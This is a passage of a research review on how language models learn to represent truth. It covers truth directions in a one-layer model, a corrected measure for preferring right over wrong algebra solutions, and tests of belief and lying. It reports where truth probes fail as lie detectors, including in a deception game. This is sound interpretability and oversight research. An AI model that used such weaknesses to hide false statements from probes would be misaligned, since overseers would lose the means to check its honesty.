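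The arithmetic corpus does not allow a test like this, because every line ends with the answer and no later text depends on it. An experimenter could add lines that have no speaker and always double the true result of the previous equation. The test would then pair a speaker with an operator that had never appeared with that speaker in the training text. After "D | 37 op 58 = 63", a model that used D's answer would write 126. If it wrote 148, it would be using the true answer, 74, immediately after giving the false one.

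## A one-layer model that learns to separate true from false statements

Ravfogel and colleagues created a corpus in which, unlike in the arithmetic corpus, later text depends on whether an earlier statement is true. Each example contains two statements, which are either both true or both filled in at random by the program. A model can therefore predict the second statement better if it separates true first statements from false ones. It has to do so without speaker tokens or any other sign of how reliable the text is.

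In many pretrained models, a single direction separates true from false statements on quite different subjects, so that "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome" fall on opposite sides. Earlier work had not explained why next-token prediction would produce such a direction or how a transformer computes it. The researchers used a one-layer model to answer both questions because it is small enough to analyze with algebra.

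### Do false statements cluster in ordinary text?

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the assumption that, in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. The hypothesis is close to the persona idea, but it requires only that neighboring statements tend to be both true or both false, not that speakers fall into recognizable types.

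As evidence, the researchers used 71,274 event mentions from 2,913 documents, with each mention labeled by whether the event certainly happened or certainly did not ("certain-false"). The certain-false label applied to 2.09% of mentions. If these were scattered at random, two mentions would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209² = 0.00044. Among pairs from the same document, the share was 0.0009, about twice as high. The proportion of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more between documents than it would by chance.

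These figures, however, describe clusters of events that did not happen, rather than clusters of false statements. In *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge from the text alone whether each event happened. In one of their examples, a driver applied the brakes but was "unable to stop in time". The event "stop" counts as certain-false because it did not happen, although the sentence may be true. An article about a canceled concert tour would contain many such events even if every statement in it were true.

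Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the documents in *MAVEN* from the introductory sections of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts. Ravfogel and colleagues incorrectly describe the documents as news articles. The hypothesis may well hold for the web as a whole, which contains both encyclopedias and conspiracy sites, but these counts give it little support. The experiments don't depend on the counts, because the program builds the correlation into the corpus.

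### What a model gains by checking the first statement

Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, the program gives both subjects their correct attributes. Otherwise it draws both attributes at random from the full list.

Suppose two invented people, Amari and Dahl, were born in Trieste and Gdańsk respectively. A true example is "Amari Trieste Dahl Gdańsk", and a false one might be "Amari Porto Dahl Bergen". A model that has memorized all the birthplaces has to predict which of *K* cities is the last token.

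If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give Gdańsk a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K* and every other city (1 − ρ)/*K*. If it checks the first pair, it can tell almost for certain which kind of example it is reading. After "Amari Trieste" it can put nearly all its probability on Gdańsk. After "Amari Porto" it should spread its probability evenly over all *K* cities. When *K* is large, the losses in bits are:

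| | Ignoring the first pair | Checking the first pair |
|---|---|---|
| True example | −log₂ ρ | 0 |
| False example | log₂ *K* − log₂(1 − ρ) | log₂ *K* |

True examples make up a share ρ of the corpus and false ones a share 1 − ρ. Weighting the savings accordingly gives an average gain of

*H*₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ. The number of cities has dropped out.

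The gain is largest at ρ = 0.5, at 1 bit per example. At ρ = 0.99 it is only about 0.08 bits, mostly from the rare false examples. With 512 attributes, a model that ignores the first pair has a loss of about 15.6 bits on each false example, because it puts 99% of its probability on the correct attribute, while a model that checks the first pair has a loss of 9 bits. At ρ = 1 there are no false examples, so checking does not reduce the loss.

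### Expected attribute minus observed attribute

Ravfogel and colleagues heavily simplified a transformer to see how one could do the checking. Their model has one layer, and its attention gives equal weight to every token so far. Each token has an input direction in activation space, which represents that the model has read it, and an output direction, which raises its score as the next token. All these directions are at right angles to each other. Training changes only the value matrix, which determines what each token contributes to the activations.

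The researchers trained this model on 20 subjects and 20 attributes with ρ = 0.8, and a regular structure appeared in the matrix. A subject *x* with correct attribute *g*(*x*) contributes

β₁ · out(*g*(*x*)) − α₁ · in(*x*),

and an attribute *y* that belongs to subject *s*(*y*) contributes

α₂ · in(*s*(*y*)) − β₂ · out(*y*),

where all four coefficients are positive. So "Amari" adds the output direction of Trieste, the attribute the model expects, and subtracts Amari's own input direction. "Trieste" adds Amari's input direction and subtracts its own output direction.

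If all the coefficients equal 1 and Reyes is the person born in Porto, the two pairs add up like this:

- "Amari Trieste": out(Trieste) − in(Amari) + in(Amari) − out(Trieste) = 0
- "Amari Porto": out(Trieste) − in(Amari) + in(Reyes) − out(Porto)

The true pair cancels completely, so its squared length is 0. The false pair leaves four terms of length 1 at right angles to each other, so its squared length is 4. With other coefficients, a false pair's squared length exceeds a true pair's by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is always positive.

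Normalization, which rescales the activation to a fixed length, then turns this difference into a difference in confidence. At "Dahl", the activation includes a component for Gdańsk. After a true pair, nothing is left over from Amari and Trieste, so Gdańsk's component makes up more of the fixed length and the prediction is sharper. After a false pair, the four leftover terms take up some of it, so the prediction is flatter.

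If the coefficients are 1 and we leave out what the matrix adds for each position, the probability of Gdańsk is about 23% after a true pair and 16% after a false one. With coefficients of 3, which offset the averaging over three tokens, the probabilities are about 94% and 35%.

The flattening is imperfect. After "Amari Porto Dahl", the ideal prediction would be spread evenly over all the cities, but the leftover terms include the output direction of Trieste, so Trieste gets exactly the same probability as Gdańsk. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for any matrix with the structure above, the second subject's correct attribute scores higher than every other token after a true pair and ties with the first subject's correct attribute after a false pair.

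### Why the truth direction depends on normalization

A second theorem states that no linear probe can separate true from false pairs in this model without normalization. Swapping the attributes of two true pairs, "Amari Trieste" and "Dahl Gdańsk", gives two false ones, "Amari Gdańsk" and "Dahl Trieste". Before normalization, each activation is a sum of contributions from its tokens. The two true pairs together contain the same tokens as the two false pairs, so the true pairs' activations have the same total as the false pairs' activations. A linear probe's scores then have equal totals too, so both true pairs can't score above a threshold while both false pairs score below it.

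Normalization removes this obstacle because it divides by the length. At the first attribute, every activation has a component of size 1 that marks its position in the text. With coefficients of 1, normalization shrinks this component to 0.71 for a true pair and 0.58 for a false one. It shrinks more for false pairs because less of their activation cancels, so the truth direction here measures how much of the activation is left after cancellation. A probe can separate the pairs using this component alone, although it had nothing to do with truth before normalization.

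A third theorem covers how the matrix could acquire its structure. In a version of the model without positions, three large training steps are enough:

1. The first step, on predicting the first attribute, links each subject to its correct attribute.
2. The second step, on the same task, makes the subject subtract its own input direction. This increases the attribute's share of the normalized activation.
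3. The third step, on predicting the second attribute, makes the first attribute cancel what remains of the first subject, which would otherwise interfere with the prediction.

None of these steps requires a false example. The theorem holds even at ρ = 1, and when Ravfogel and colleagues trained the simplified model only on true examples, it still separated true from false pairs. The model had learned to remove the first pair because it interfered. This removal works only if the attribute is the expected one, so a false pair stands out even though the model has never seen one.

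### Facts first, truth thousands of batches later

The researchers then trained every part of a one-layer model, including the attention and the input directions, and no longer required those directions to be at right angles. This version had 512 subjects, 512 attributes, activations of 256 numbers and a ρ of 0.99. They trained it five times from different random starting points, and during each run they fitted linear probes on equal numbers of true and false examples.

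The model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples. By then it predicted the correct attribute in more than 99% of true examples. In false examples, it also gave the second subject's correct attribute a probability close to 1, even though that attribute is almost always the wrong prediction there.

The probes abruptly began to separate true from false examples only at around batch 7,500. By then the model had trained on about a million examples, roughly 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the correct attribute after a false first pair. This timing suggests that the model uses the information the probes detect, though an intervention would be stronger evidence.

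For thousands of batches, the model had stored the facts but predicted Dahl's birthplace just as confidently after "Amari Porto" as after "Amari Trieste". A probe during that period would have found no truth direction, but that would not have meant the model didn't know where Amari was born.

The fully trained model uses a variant of the same cancellation. The input directions of a subject and its correct attribute became roughly opposite along their main axis of variation, so a true pair averages to almost zero. As the theory predicts, probes failed before normalization and succeeded immediately after it. When the researchers fixed the input directions at random values, the matrix looked much like the one in the simplified model. Training the input directions as well made the results vary more from run to run.

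The probe separated true from false statements better at the second subject, from which the model predicts the second attribute, than at the first attribute. In models with 512 to 4,096 facts and activations of 64 to 256 numbers, the area under the probe's ROC curve was between 0.75 and 0.96 at the second subject. At the first attribute it was between 0.50 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Models with activations of only 32 numbers showed no separation at either position.

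Truth probes often read the activations at the last token of a statement, as Sturgeon and colleagues' probes did. In this one-layer model, such a probe would have missed nearly all of the truth signal, because the model computes it one token later, where it helps predict the next token. In four of five runs with three layers, however, the model computed the signal at the first attribute and then copied it to the second subject.

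### When every training example is true

Raising ρ delayed the separation. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, when only one example in a thousand was false, but not at ρ = 1. The result at ρ = 1 contradicts the simplified model, which predicts separation even without false examples.

Trainable attention probably makes the difference. If all examples are true, the first pair contains nothing that helps to predict the second attribute, and "Amari" still adds a component for Trieste that competes with Gdańsk. Ravfogel and colleagues show that training then shifts the attention toward "Dahl" itself. The model can remove the first pair's influence by no longer attending to it, so it doesn't have to cancel that influence, and nothing at "Dahl" shows whether the pair was false. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why separation still develops with trainable attention when ρ is slightly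 below 1.

Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and Hron and colleagues' triples contain only true statements. Training on such text doesn't reward a model for tracking whether earlier statements are true, so the model may learn the facts perfectly and still have no truth direction of this kind. An experimenter who wants a truth direction should probably include some false statements, and a small share may be enough.

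### Small models trained on facts in English

Because sequences of four arbitrary tokens are very unlike language, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models from scratch on CounterFact, a collection of simple English statements of fact, such as where people were born or which languages they speak. They made false versions by replacing the attribute with another from the same relation, such as a different birthplace. They then paired statements so that both were true or both were false, with ρ = 0.99.

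These models were ordinary small transformers with feed-forward layers, two attention heads per layer and activations of 256 numbers. Most had two, five or nine layers. The researchers trained each model on a single relation and repeated the experiment with five relations.

The models again memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. Their predictions on false examples then became less certain. For the relation "works in", the true and false examples were almost perfectly separable in the final layer by the end of training, and the probability of the correct attribute after a false statement had declined. Memorization took about the same time in every run, but this decline was faster in some runs than in others. In a one-layer model, the probe's accuracy rose early, dipped and then rose again.

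The exact cancellation from the simplified model can't carry over unchanged, because it relies on every attribute belonging to a single subject. Many people work in the same place, so a workplace doesn't identify a person. The model could still add the expected attribute and subtract the observed one, even if it could no longer cancel the subject. With coefficients of 1, a true pair would then have a squared length of 1 and a false pair would have a squared length of 3. The CounterFact results show the same order of events in a more realistic setting, but they don't establish that the models use this mechanism.

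They also leave the original puzzle partly unsolved. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to explain why one direction separates true from false statements about both arithmetic and capital cities, but each of their models learned only one relation. A model trained on several relations might develop one shared truth direction or a separate one for each. The cancellation gives some reason to expect a shared direction, since a probe that uses only the length of the activation doesn't need information about which attribute failed to match. The researchers leave this question to future work.

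### "True" means frequent

In this corpus, the correct attribute is the one that most often follows the subject. Nothing in the training text refers to anything outside it, so if the person who wrote the fact table had mistakenly entered Porto as Amari's birthplace, the model would have learned to treat "Amari Porto" as true and "Amari Trieste" as false.

The true answer stands out even at ρ = 0.5, because Trieste follows Amari in about half of the examples, while each of the other 511 attributes follows in only about 0.1%. If the false examples always gave Amari's birthplace as Porto, nothing in the text would show which version is true, which is also the case in the arithmetic corpus.

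Real falsehoods are often repeated like this, because people pass on the same misconceptions. Pretrained models can confuse what is true with what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by putting obviously true or false claims in the prompt, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then having models judge misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that goes by what sounds true does badly on these. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, and more training did not steadily improve them.

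The correlation between the two statements is also far stronger than in ordinary text. In the toy corpus, if the first statement is false, the second is false too, unless a random draw happens to be right. If falsehoods clustered only as strongly as the certain-false events in the Wikipedia articles, a false statement would raise the chance that another one is false from 2.1% to about 4.3%. Knowing whether one earlier statement is true would then save about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits under perfect correlation at the same error rate, so the incentive to track truth would be some 500 times weaker. The hypothesis could still hold in practice, because a long document contains many earlier statements to learn from and some parts of the web surely contain denser clusters of falsehoods. But the toy corpus shows only that a strong correlation is enough to produce a truth direction.

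Ravfogel and colleagues themselves present the mechanism as one of several that might produce one.

### Whether the text is false and whether the model is lying

When the model reaches "Dahl", a probe along the truth direction shows whether the preceding pair was false. Since both pairs in an example are of the same kind, it also shows whether the next attribute is likely to be false. These two properties almost always coincide in the corpus, so the experiment can't determine which one the direction represents.

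Neither of them amounts to lying. Suppose the model reads "Amari Porto Dahl", where Porto is the wrong birthplace for Amari, and continues with "Bergen". It has stored Dahl's real birthplace, Gdańsk, and would have written it after a true pair. The usual workaround, asking the same question twice, would therefore count "Bergen" as a lie. But the model has only learned that a text with one wrong birthplace gives the next one at random, so "Bergen" is a reasonable continuation.

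A detector based on this direction could also miss real lies. If a model wrote a false birthplace after a series of true statements, the direction would indicate "true" until the false word was in the text. It would then react as if someone else had written the word, for instance in a novel or a user's question. And if the model had learned a wrong birthplace, the direction would mark its honest mistake as true and a correction as false.

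Adding one more token to the corpus could separate these possibilities. In some examples, the program would insert it after a true first pair to signal that the second attribute will be random. If the probe at "Dahl" still indicated "true" while the model spread its probability over all the cities, the direction would track the preceding text. If the probe switched to "false", the direction would track the upcoming falsehood. Only a direction of the second kind could be used to detect a false statement before the model makes it, but it would not distinguish a lie from the imitation of an unreliable source.

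Studies of pretrained models give some support to the view that truth directions depend on the surrounding text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that false sentences in the prompt made Llama 3 8B less likely to complete the next sentence correctly. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that a statement's position along such directions shifted with the sentences before it. The shift was reasonable when those sentences supported or contradicted the statement, but it often happened even when they should have made no difference. The study's interventions also suggested that the directions help carry information from earlier sentences to later ones, as the truth signal does in the one-layer model.

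Truth probes have had mixed results as lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines one that was trained on plain factual statements and can perform poorly when the same model is chatting with a user. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that in a game where a model could deceive, truth probes did not consistently rank its lies below its honest answers. A control experiment applied the probes to responses that gave no answer, so none was more of a lie than another. The probes' scores still distinguished which instructions the model had received.

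## A corpus that gives right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In the corpus of paired facts, the true answer was also the most frequent one, so a model that had learned only frequencies would seem to have learned the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) gave each mathematics problem one right solution and one wrong one, so frequency can't explain any preference a model shows for the right one.

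Krestnikov expected models to prefer whichever solutions are easier to compress. The loss, added up over a corpus, is the number of bits needed to store the corpus using the model, so training to lower the loss is also training to compress. One rule of algebra accounts for thousands of right solutions, while the model has to memorize errors without a pattern one by one. But a false rule applied consistently can be as compact as the true one, and then the model should not prefer either.

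### Random errors and a consistent false rule

The main corpus has 5,000 problems of four types: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and finding derivatives. A program writes a step-by-step solution to each problem and then a second solution with an error. For the problem "Expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x", the solutions could be:

- Right: 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15.
- Random error: 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. The program changes one step, in a different way for each problem.
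- Consistent false rule: 6x + 5 − 4x = 2x + 5. The program always multiplies out brackets as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch, some on a corpus in which all the wrong solutions contained random errors and others on one in which all the wrong solutions followed a false rule.

The first version of the study, from March 2026, mainly used pairwise accuracy, the share of test problems on which the model gives the right solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. In a later set of runs, pairwise accuracy was 87.4% for the largest model trained with random errors. It stayed near 50% when the errors followed a consistent false rule. Most of the 87.4% comes from the way the comparison works, so it doesn't show a strong preference for the truth.

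### How a model without a preference wins every comparison

Suppose a test problem has four possible random errors, all equally likely. The model can do the algebra, and it has learned that half of all solutions are wrong. If it reproduces these frequencies, it gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. The right solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, so pairwise accuracy is 100%, even though the wrong solutions together are as probable as the right one.

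*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with multiple-choice questions. Different wordings of the right answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability, so a wrong option can end up with a higher probability. In Krestnikov's corpus, the split helps the right answer because the probability of being wrong is divided among different errors.

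The remedy is to count all the possible errors together. The full share is

P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrongₙ)),

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program could have written for the problem. In the example it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 50%. This is the null value, the score of a model that reproduces training frequencies without any preference for the truth. It stays at 50% however many errors are possible, because half the solutions in the corpus are right.

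If we counted only the error the program picked, the same model would score 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 80%. The null value of that measure depends on the number of possible errors, so a score well above 50% may be no higher than the null value.

A known program writes the errors, so a second program can list them all. The second program also checks that each error in the corpus is on the list, and stops if one is missing.

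### A small preference at 86 million parameters

With random errors, the two measures give very different pictures:

| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy | Full share (null value 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |

The largest model prefers right solutions by only 9 points. Its score is 77.6% if we count only the single error in the corpus. Comparing that score or the pairwise accuracy with 50% would overstate the preference by a factor of three to four.

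The smallest model wins 72% of its comparisons while giving more than four fifths of the probability to wrong solutions. This may reflect poor algebra rather than a preference for wrong solutions, because a model that is bad at algebra spreads its probability over many answers, and most of the answers on the list are wrong. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, where the full share should be 100%. It was 64% at 3.5 million parameters and 99.7% at 86 million. Poor algebra can only lower the share, so it can't explain a share above 50%.

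A second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, gave almost the same result at 86 million parameters (59.4%). Training on a third corpus, of 500,000 texts, ended before the models had read half of it. On this corpus, the 86-million-parameter model reached only 45.5% on problems whose right and wrong solutions were equally long. Two larger models with a newer design, at 418 and 474 million parameters, reached 56.8% and 54.9%. So the preference seems to appear only once a model is good enough at the mathematics, and even then it is modest.

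The preference for right solutions also holds when errors outnumber them. With four random errors for each right solution, the null value is 20%, and the 86-million-parameter model gave right solutions 36.1%. As errors per problem increased from one to four, the model's excess over the null value grew from 6 points to 16, while its pairwise accuracy fell from 88.7% to 76.3%. Part of the growth in the excess comes from differences in solution length. On problems with equally long solutions, the excess grew from 7 points to 11, with only two runs per condition.

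A user of such a model would see more right answers than a 59% share suggests. Krestnikov had models write their own solutions to 500 problems, always choosing the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.6% for models trained with a consistent false rule. This gap probably also arises partly because random errors split the probability among different wrong answers. A right answer with a probability of 50% is the most probable if each wrong answer has 12.5%, so a model can regularly give right answers just because the errors in its training text differ from each other.

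### No preference against a consistent false rule

When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the right solution's share in the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and a text usually becomes less probable with each additional character. When both solutions were the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

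With a false rule there is only one wrong solution per problem, so pairwise accuracy can't be inflated by splitting. It is therefore safe to use for asking what happens when one version is more common. Krestnikov tested this with the smallest model, on the corpus where each problem appears once:

| Right / false solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model preferred the false rule |
|---|---|
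| 50 / 50 | 53% |
| 40 / 60 | 72% |
| 30 / 70 | 85% |
| 20 / 80 | 90% |

A modest majority of false solutions in the corpus was enough to make the model favor the false rule on most problems. These percentages measure how often the model preferred one solution to the other, not how much probability it gave either. A model that reproduced the 40/60 split exactly would give the false solution a probability of 60% every time, and so prefer it in 100% of pairs. The results therefore fit a model that follows frequency imperfectly, and they are no evidence that the true rule has any advantage of its own.

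There is an exception in a separate series of corpora that vary in how complicated the errors are. The simplest corpus in that series also has a single false rule, but models of every size preferred the right answer, with shares from 55.6% at 86 million parameters to 63.0% at 12 million. A transformer may learn one rule more easily than another even when both are easy to state, which could explain the preference, but no experiment has established the cause. The finding that consistent errors remove the preference therefore does not hold for every false rule.

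Evidence against the false rule did not help much either. In an experiment from the first version, the false rule for multiplication was a × b = a × (b − 1), and some texts followed the rule's prediction with an observation. For 10 × 5, the rule predicts 40 items, but someone counts 50. On test problems without observations, the models still preferred the right solution only about 49% of the time. The false rule's answer is always too low by a, so a model can learn this pattern and keep the rule.

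Building a check into the problem itself had more effect. When Krestnikov linked problems so that a calculation from another area of mathematics tested the result, pairwise accuracy against the false rule rose to 60–71%. But there is no full share for these problems, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from a preference for the truth.

### When the model can tell which error is coming

Random errors take more forms than the errors from a consistent false rule, and the model can't predict which one will appear. A further control keeps several possible errors but lets the model predict which one will appear.

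In this control, the wrong answer to a × b is the right product plus a number from a fixed table with ten entries. One digit, calculated from the problem, determines which entry. If the entry for 12 × 7 is 6, the wrong answer is always 90. A model that learns this system can predict the exact error for a problem it has never seen.

With these learnable errors, the full share of the right answer was about 43% to 45% in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. With random errors, it was above 50% in the two smallest of these models. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, the models learned the system less well, and the share rose back toward 50%.

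The models had learned the system only partly, and Krestnikov doesn't claim that they now preferred the wrong answer. When the right answer was compared with only the error that the system picks, it still got 64% to 72% of the probability. If the right answer has a probability of 44% overall, that leaves very roughly 20% for the predicted error and more than 30% for other wrong answers. The models may have become less sure of the right answer. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at both. Still, the control suggests that the preference for right answers depends on the errors being unpredictable, because the preference went away in models that were large enough to show it.

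### What the full list of errors overturned

The first version had reported that two competing false rules are enough to restore the preference for the truth. When the program picked one of two false rules at random for each problem, pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 78%, and with ten rules it reached 88%. Krestnikov called this the most revealing result and attributed it to the extra information a model needs to remember which rule goes with which problem.

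The later version withdraws the claim. When two false rules are equally common, a model with no preference gives the right solution 50% and each wrong one 25%, so the right solution wins every time. The full share was almost the same with one false rule (47.9%) as with two (47.8%), and it fell to 38.7% with ten.

Krestnikov has also dropped the broader claim that the preference grows as errors become harder to compress. In the series of corpora with increasingly complicated errors, the full share at 86 million parameters was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so it was highest where the errors were simplest. Krestnikov still offers compression as a possible interpretation of the difference between random errors and a consistent false rule, but no longer claims that the experiments measured it.

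Another headline result came from 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program replaced names either at random or consistently, for example turning every "France" into "Japan". Models preferred the original paragraph in about 71% of pairs with random replacements and 46% with consistent ones. The 46% is still informative because each paragraph has only one consistently altered version, but the 71% is not, because a model without any preference would score close to 100% on the random replacements.

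Listing the errors did not fix the Wikipedia result. Paragraphs with a single name had an average of 2,764 possible false versions. Even models trained only on the original paragraphs gave the true version a share of just 1.7% to 5.6%, because the tiny probabilities of thousands of alternatives added up to far more than the probability of the right name. The full share works for short solutions with a few possible errors and a competent model, but it fails on text much simpler than ordinary text.

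One author, Krestnikov, ran all these experiments, and nearly all the remaining evidence comes from one family of computer-generated mathematics problems. Several of the larger models had only two runs. But Krestnikov has published the programs that generate the corpora and list the errors, so others can check the results. The arithmetic behind the corrected measure doesn't depend on the experiments and applies to any test that compares one true answer with one of many false ones.

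### Two biographies of the same person

Two other studies used contradictory biographies of invented people. Both started from pretrained models, so although the invented facts were new, the models handled them with habits already learned in pretraining.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) used two conflicting sets of facts about each of 1,000 people. One set appeared in five biographies in one style, such as that of a newspaper, and the other in five biographies in another style, such as that of a novel. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on all the biographies and compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions of each fact. Because each fact had only two versions, the comparison was not distorted by probability being split among several alternatives.

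The model preferred the newspaper's version to the novel's in 63.9% of pairs, and a correctly spelled version to a misspelled one in 59.5%. It preferred newspapers about as often when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it was not just matching their style. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

The researchers suspected that the models had learned during pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, they added neutral biographies that mostly agreed with the first group. The model then tended to prefer the first group's version for other people too, about whom each group had written just one biography. It could learn this preference even when both groups used the same newspaper and differed only in whether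 its volume number was below or above 1,000.

The same method could undo the preference for newspaper style, which disappeared when the neutral biographies supported newspapers and novels equally and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. This resembles the arithmetic experiment with truthful and untruthful speakers, where the model predicted what a speaker would say about a new operator based on similar speakers. How often a source agrees with other text can determine which version a model prefers, whether or not that text is true.

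Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, removed most such cues. They further trained four pretrained models, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 people. Half of these people had a second biography that named a different university or employer. The two versions had the same style and appeared equally often, and each model gave the second version for roughly half of the people who had two. In GPT-2 XL, which the researchers examined most closely, the average difference between the two versions' probabilities was close to zero.

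To see where the contradiction had its effect, Pham and colleagues compared each model with a copy trained without the second biographies. In GPT-2 XL, certainty about an answer rose steadily in both up to layer 40 of 48, then kept rising in the copy but fell in the model trained on contradictory biographies. The researchers then amplified the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that contributed most to the first version. This switched the answer from the second version to the first in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, but worked less well for real-world contradictions.

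They tentatively suggest that a model stores both versions separately and gives whichever one the prompt activates more strongly. They found no general mechanism for settling contradictions, but their search method was fairly crude. If they are right, a different prompt could make the model name the other university without any change in what it has stored. Testers who use the usual workaround of asking the same question twice could then count an unsettled contradiction as a lie.

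### The answer key and the model's own preference

In Pham and colleagues' biographies, one university counts as true only because the experimenters label each person's first biography the ground truth. The same is true of the speakers' two answers in the arithmetic corpus. In the algebra corpus, the right solution is mathematically correct, but a model trained with a consistent false rule still has no general tendency to prefer the correct solution.

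Suppose the false rule supplies 80% of the solutions in a model's training corpus, and the model, asked to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, answers 2x + 5. The model probably ranks this answer above the correct one, 2x + 15, so as far as that ranking reflects a belief, the false answer is the honest one. A tester who used the answer key as a record of the model's beliefs might call it a lie, because the model had seen the right method many times. If the two rules were equally common, the model might have no preference, and neither answer would contradict a belief.

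As with Amari's birthplace, the experimenter therefore has to measure the model's preference on each problem beforehand. An average over the test set isn't enough, because a 59% share could combine problems on which the model is nearly certain with others on which it is guessing. If the corpus has many possible errors, the measurement also has to include all of them. Otherwise the model will seem to believe the right answer when its doubt is only spread across several wrong ones.

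Even a clear preference in direct answers is only one test of belief. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight language models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. The misled models gave the false answer to 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but in games that required decisions based on the same facts, the false documents shifted their choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Correcting the models with true documents restored the right answers but did not undo the effect on their decisions.

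## What the cases establish about belief and lying, and where they fall short

To call a false answer a lie, a researcher has to establish five claims, each harder to prove than the last: the true fact was in the corpus, the model stored it, the model can use it, the model treats it as true, and the model knowingly states something else. The table shows which of these claims each of the six cases establishes, and by what test.

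| Case | In the corpus | Stored | Usable | Treated as true | Knowingly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Yes, by lookup | Yes, by completing biographies | Yes, by new questions, if the biographies vary | Not tested | Not tested |
| Knowledge graph | Yes, by lookup | Mostly, by completing triples | Not testable with a single wording | Not tested | Not tested |
| Games and hidden states | Yes, by calculating the state | Yes, by new games and sequences | Yes, by the same test | Yes, for predictions, by editing activations | No statements to test |
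| Arithmetic speakers | Yes, both answers | Yes, both answers, by probes | Yes, by new pairings of speaker and operator | Not shown | Not shown |
| Paired facts | Yes, by lookup | Yes, by completing true pairs | Not tested in new wordings | Partly, by a truth direction and lower confidence after a false pair | Not tested |
| Contradictory mathematics | Yes, both solutions | Yes, by new problems | Yes, by the same test | Slightly, if errors are random, by the full share | Not tested |

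The evidence of belief and the evidence of false statements come from different models. Editing a game-playing model's internal representation of the board changes its moves as the rules require, but the model never describes the board. The arithmetic model in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* makes false statements when it answers as an untruthful speaker. Probes can read both the true and the false answer from its activations, but there is no evidence that it treats the true one as true.

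### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system trained only to predict text might still track the truth. They reply to some critics, who say such a system can't really know anything, that this confuses the goal of training with the means a system finds to reach it. Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, yet humans track the truth about many things along the way. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a text predictor does too, and a model can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

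Accuracy means that the supposed belief is right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. With web-trained models, researchers have to judge which questions those are, and the settled facts they choose tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe may detect one of those properties instead of truth. If the corpus is known, researchers can list what the model ought to know. They can also separate truth from other properties, for instance by making a false statement appear more often in the corpus than the true one.

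A known corpus also makes it practical to judge beliefs by how reasonable they are given the training text. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this alternative for large models because nobody can tell which falsehoods a reader of most of the web should reasonably believe. For the hidden-state models, anyone can calculate the reasonable belief as a number.

Coherence requires consistent answers across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested a truth probe that other researchers had trained on simple statements. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A program could easily generate every negation and combination of the facts in a table, along with the right answers. The six corpora contain hardly any such statements, so most of this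 criterion remains untested. The main exception is the experiment on hidden causes, where editing the model's belief changed two predictions in the way Bayes' rule requires.

Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work for every subject. A direction that meant "true" in statements about cities and "false" in statements about numbers would fail. The criterion is mainly practical, since researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers themselves. Knowing the corpus doesn't help much in testing uniformity, because small corpora cover few subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their English-language models on a single relation, so a truth direction in one of these models could not be tested on a second subject.

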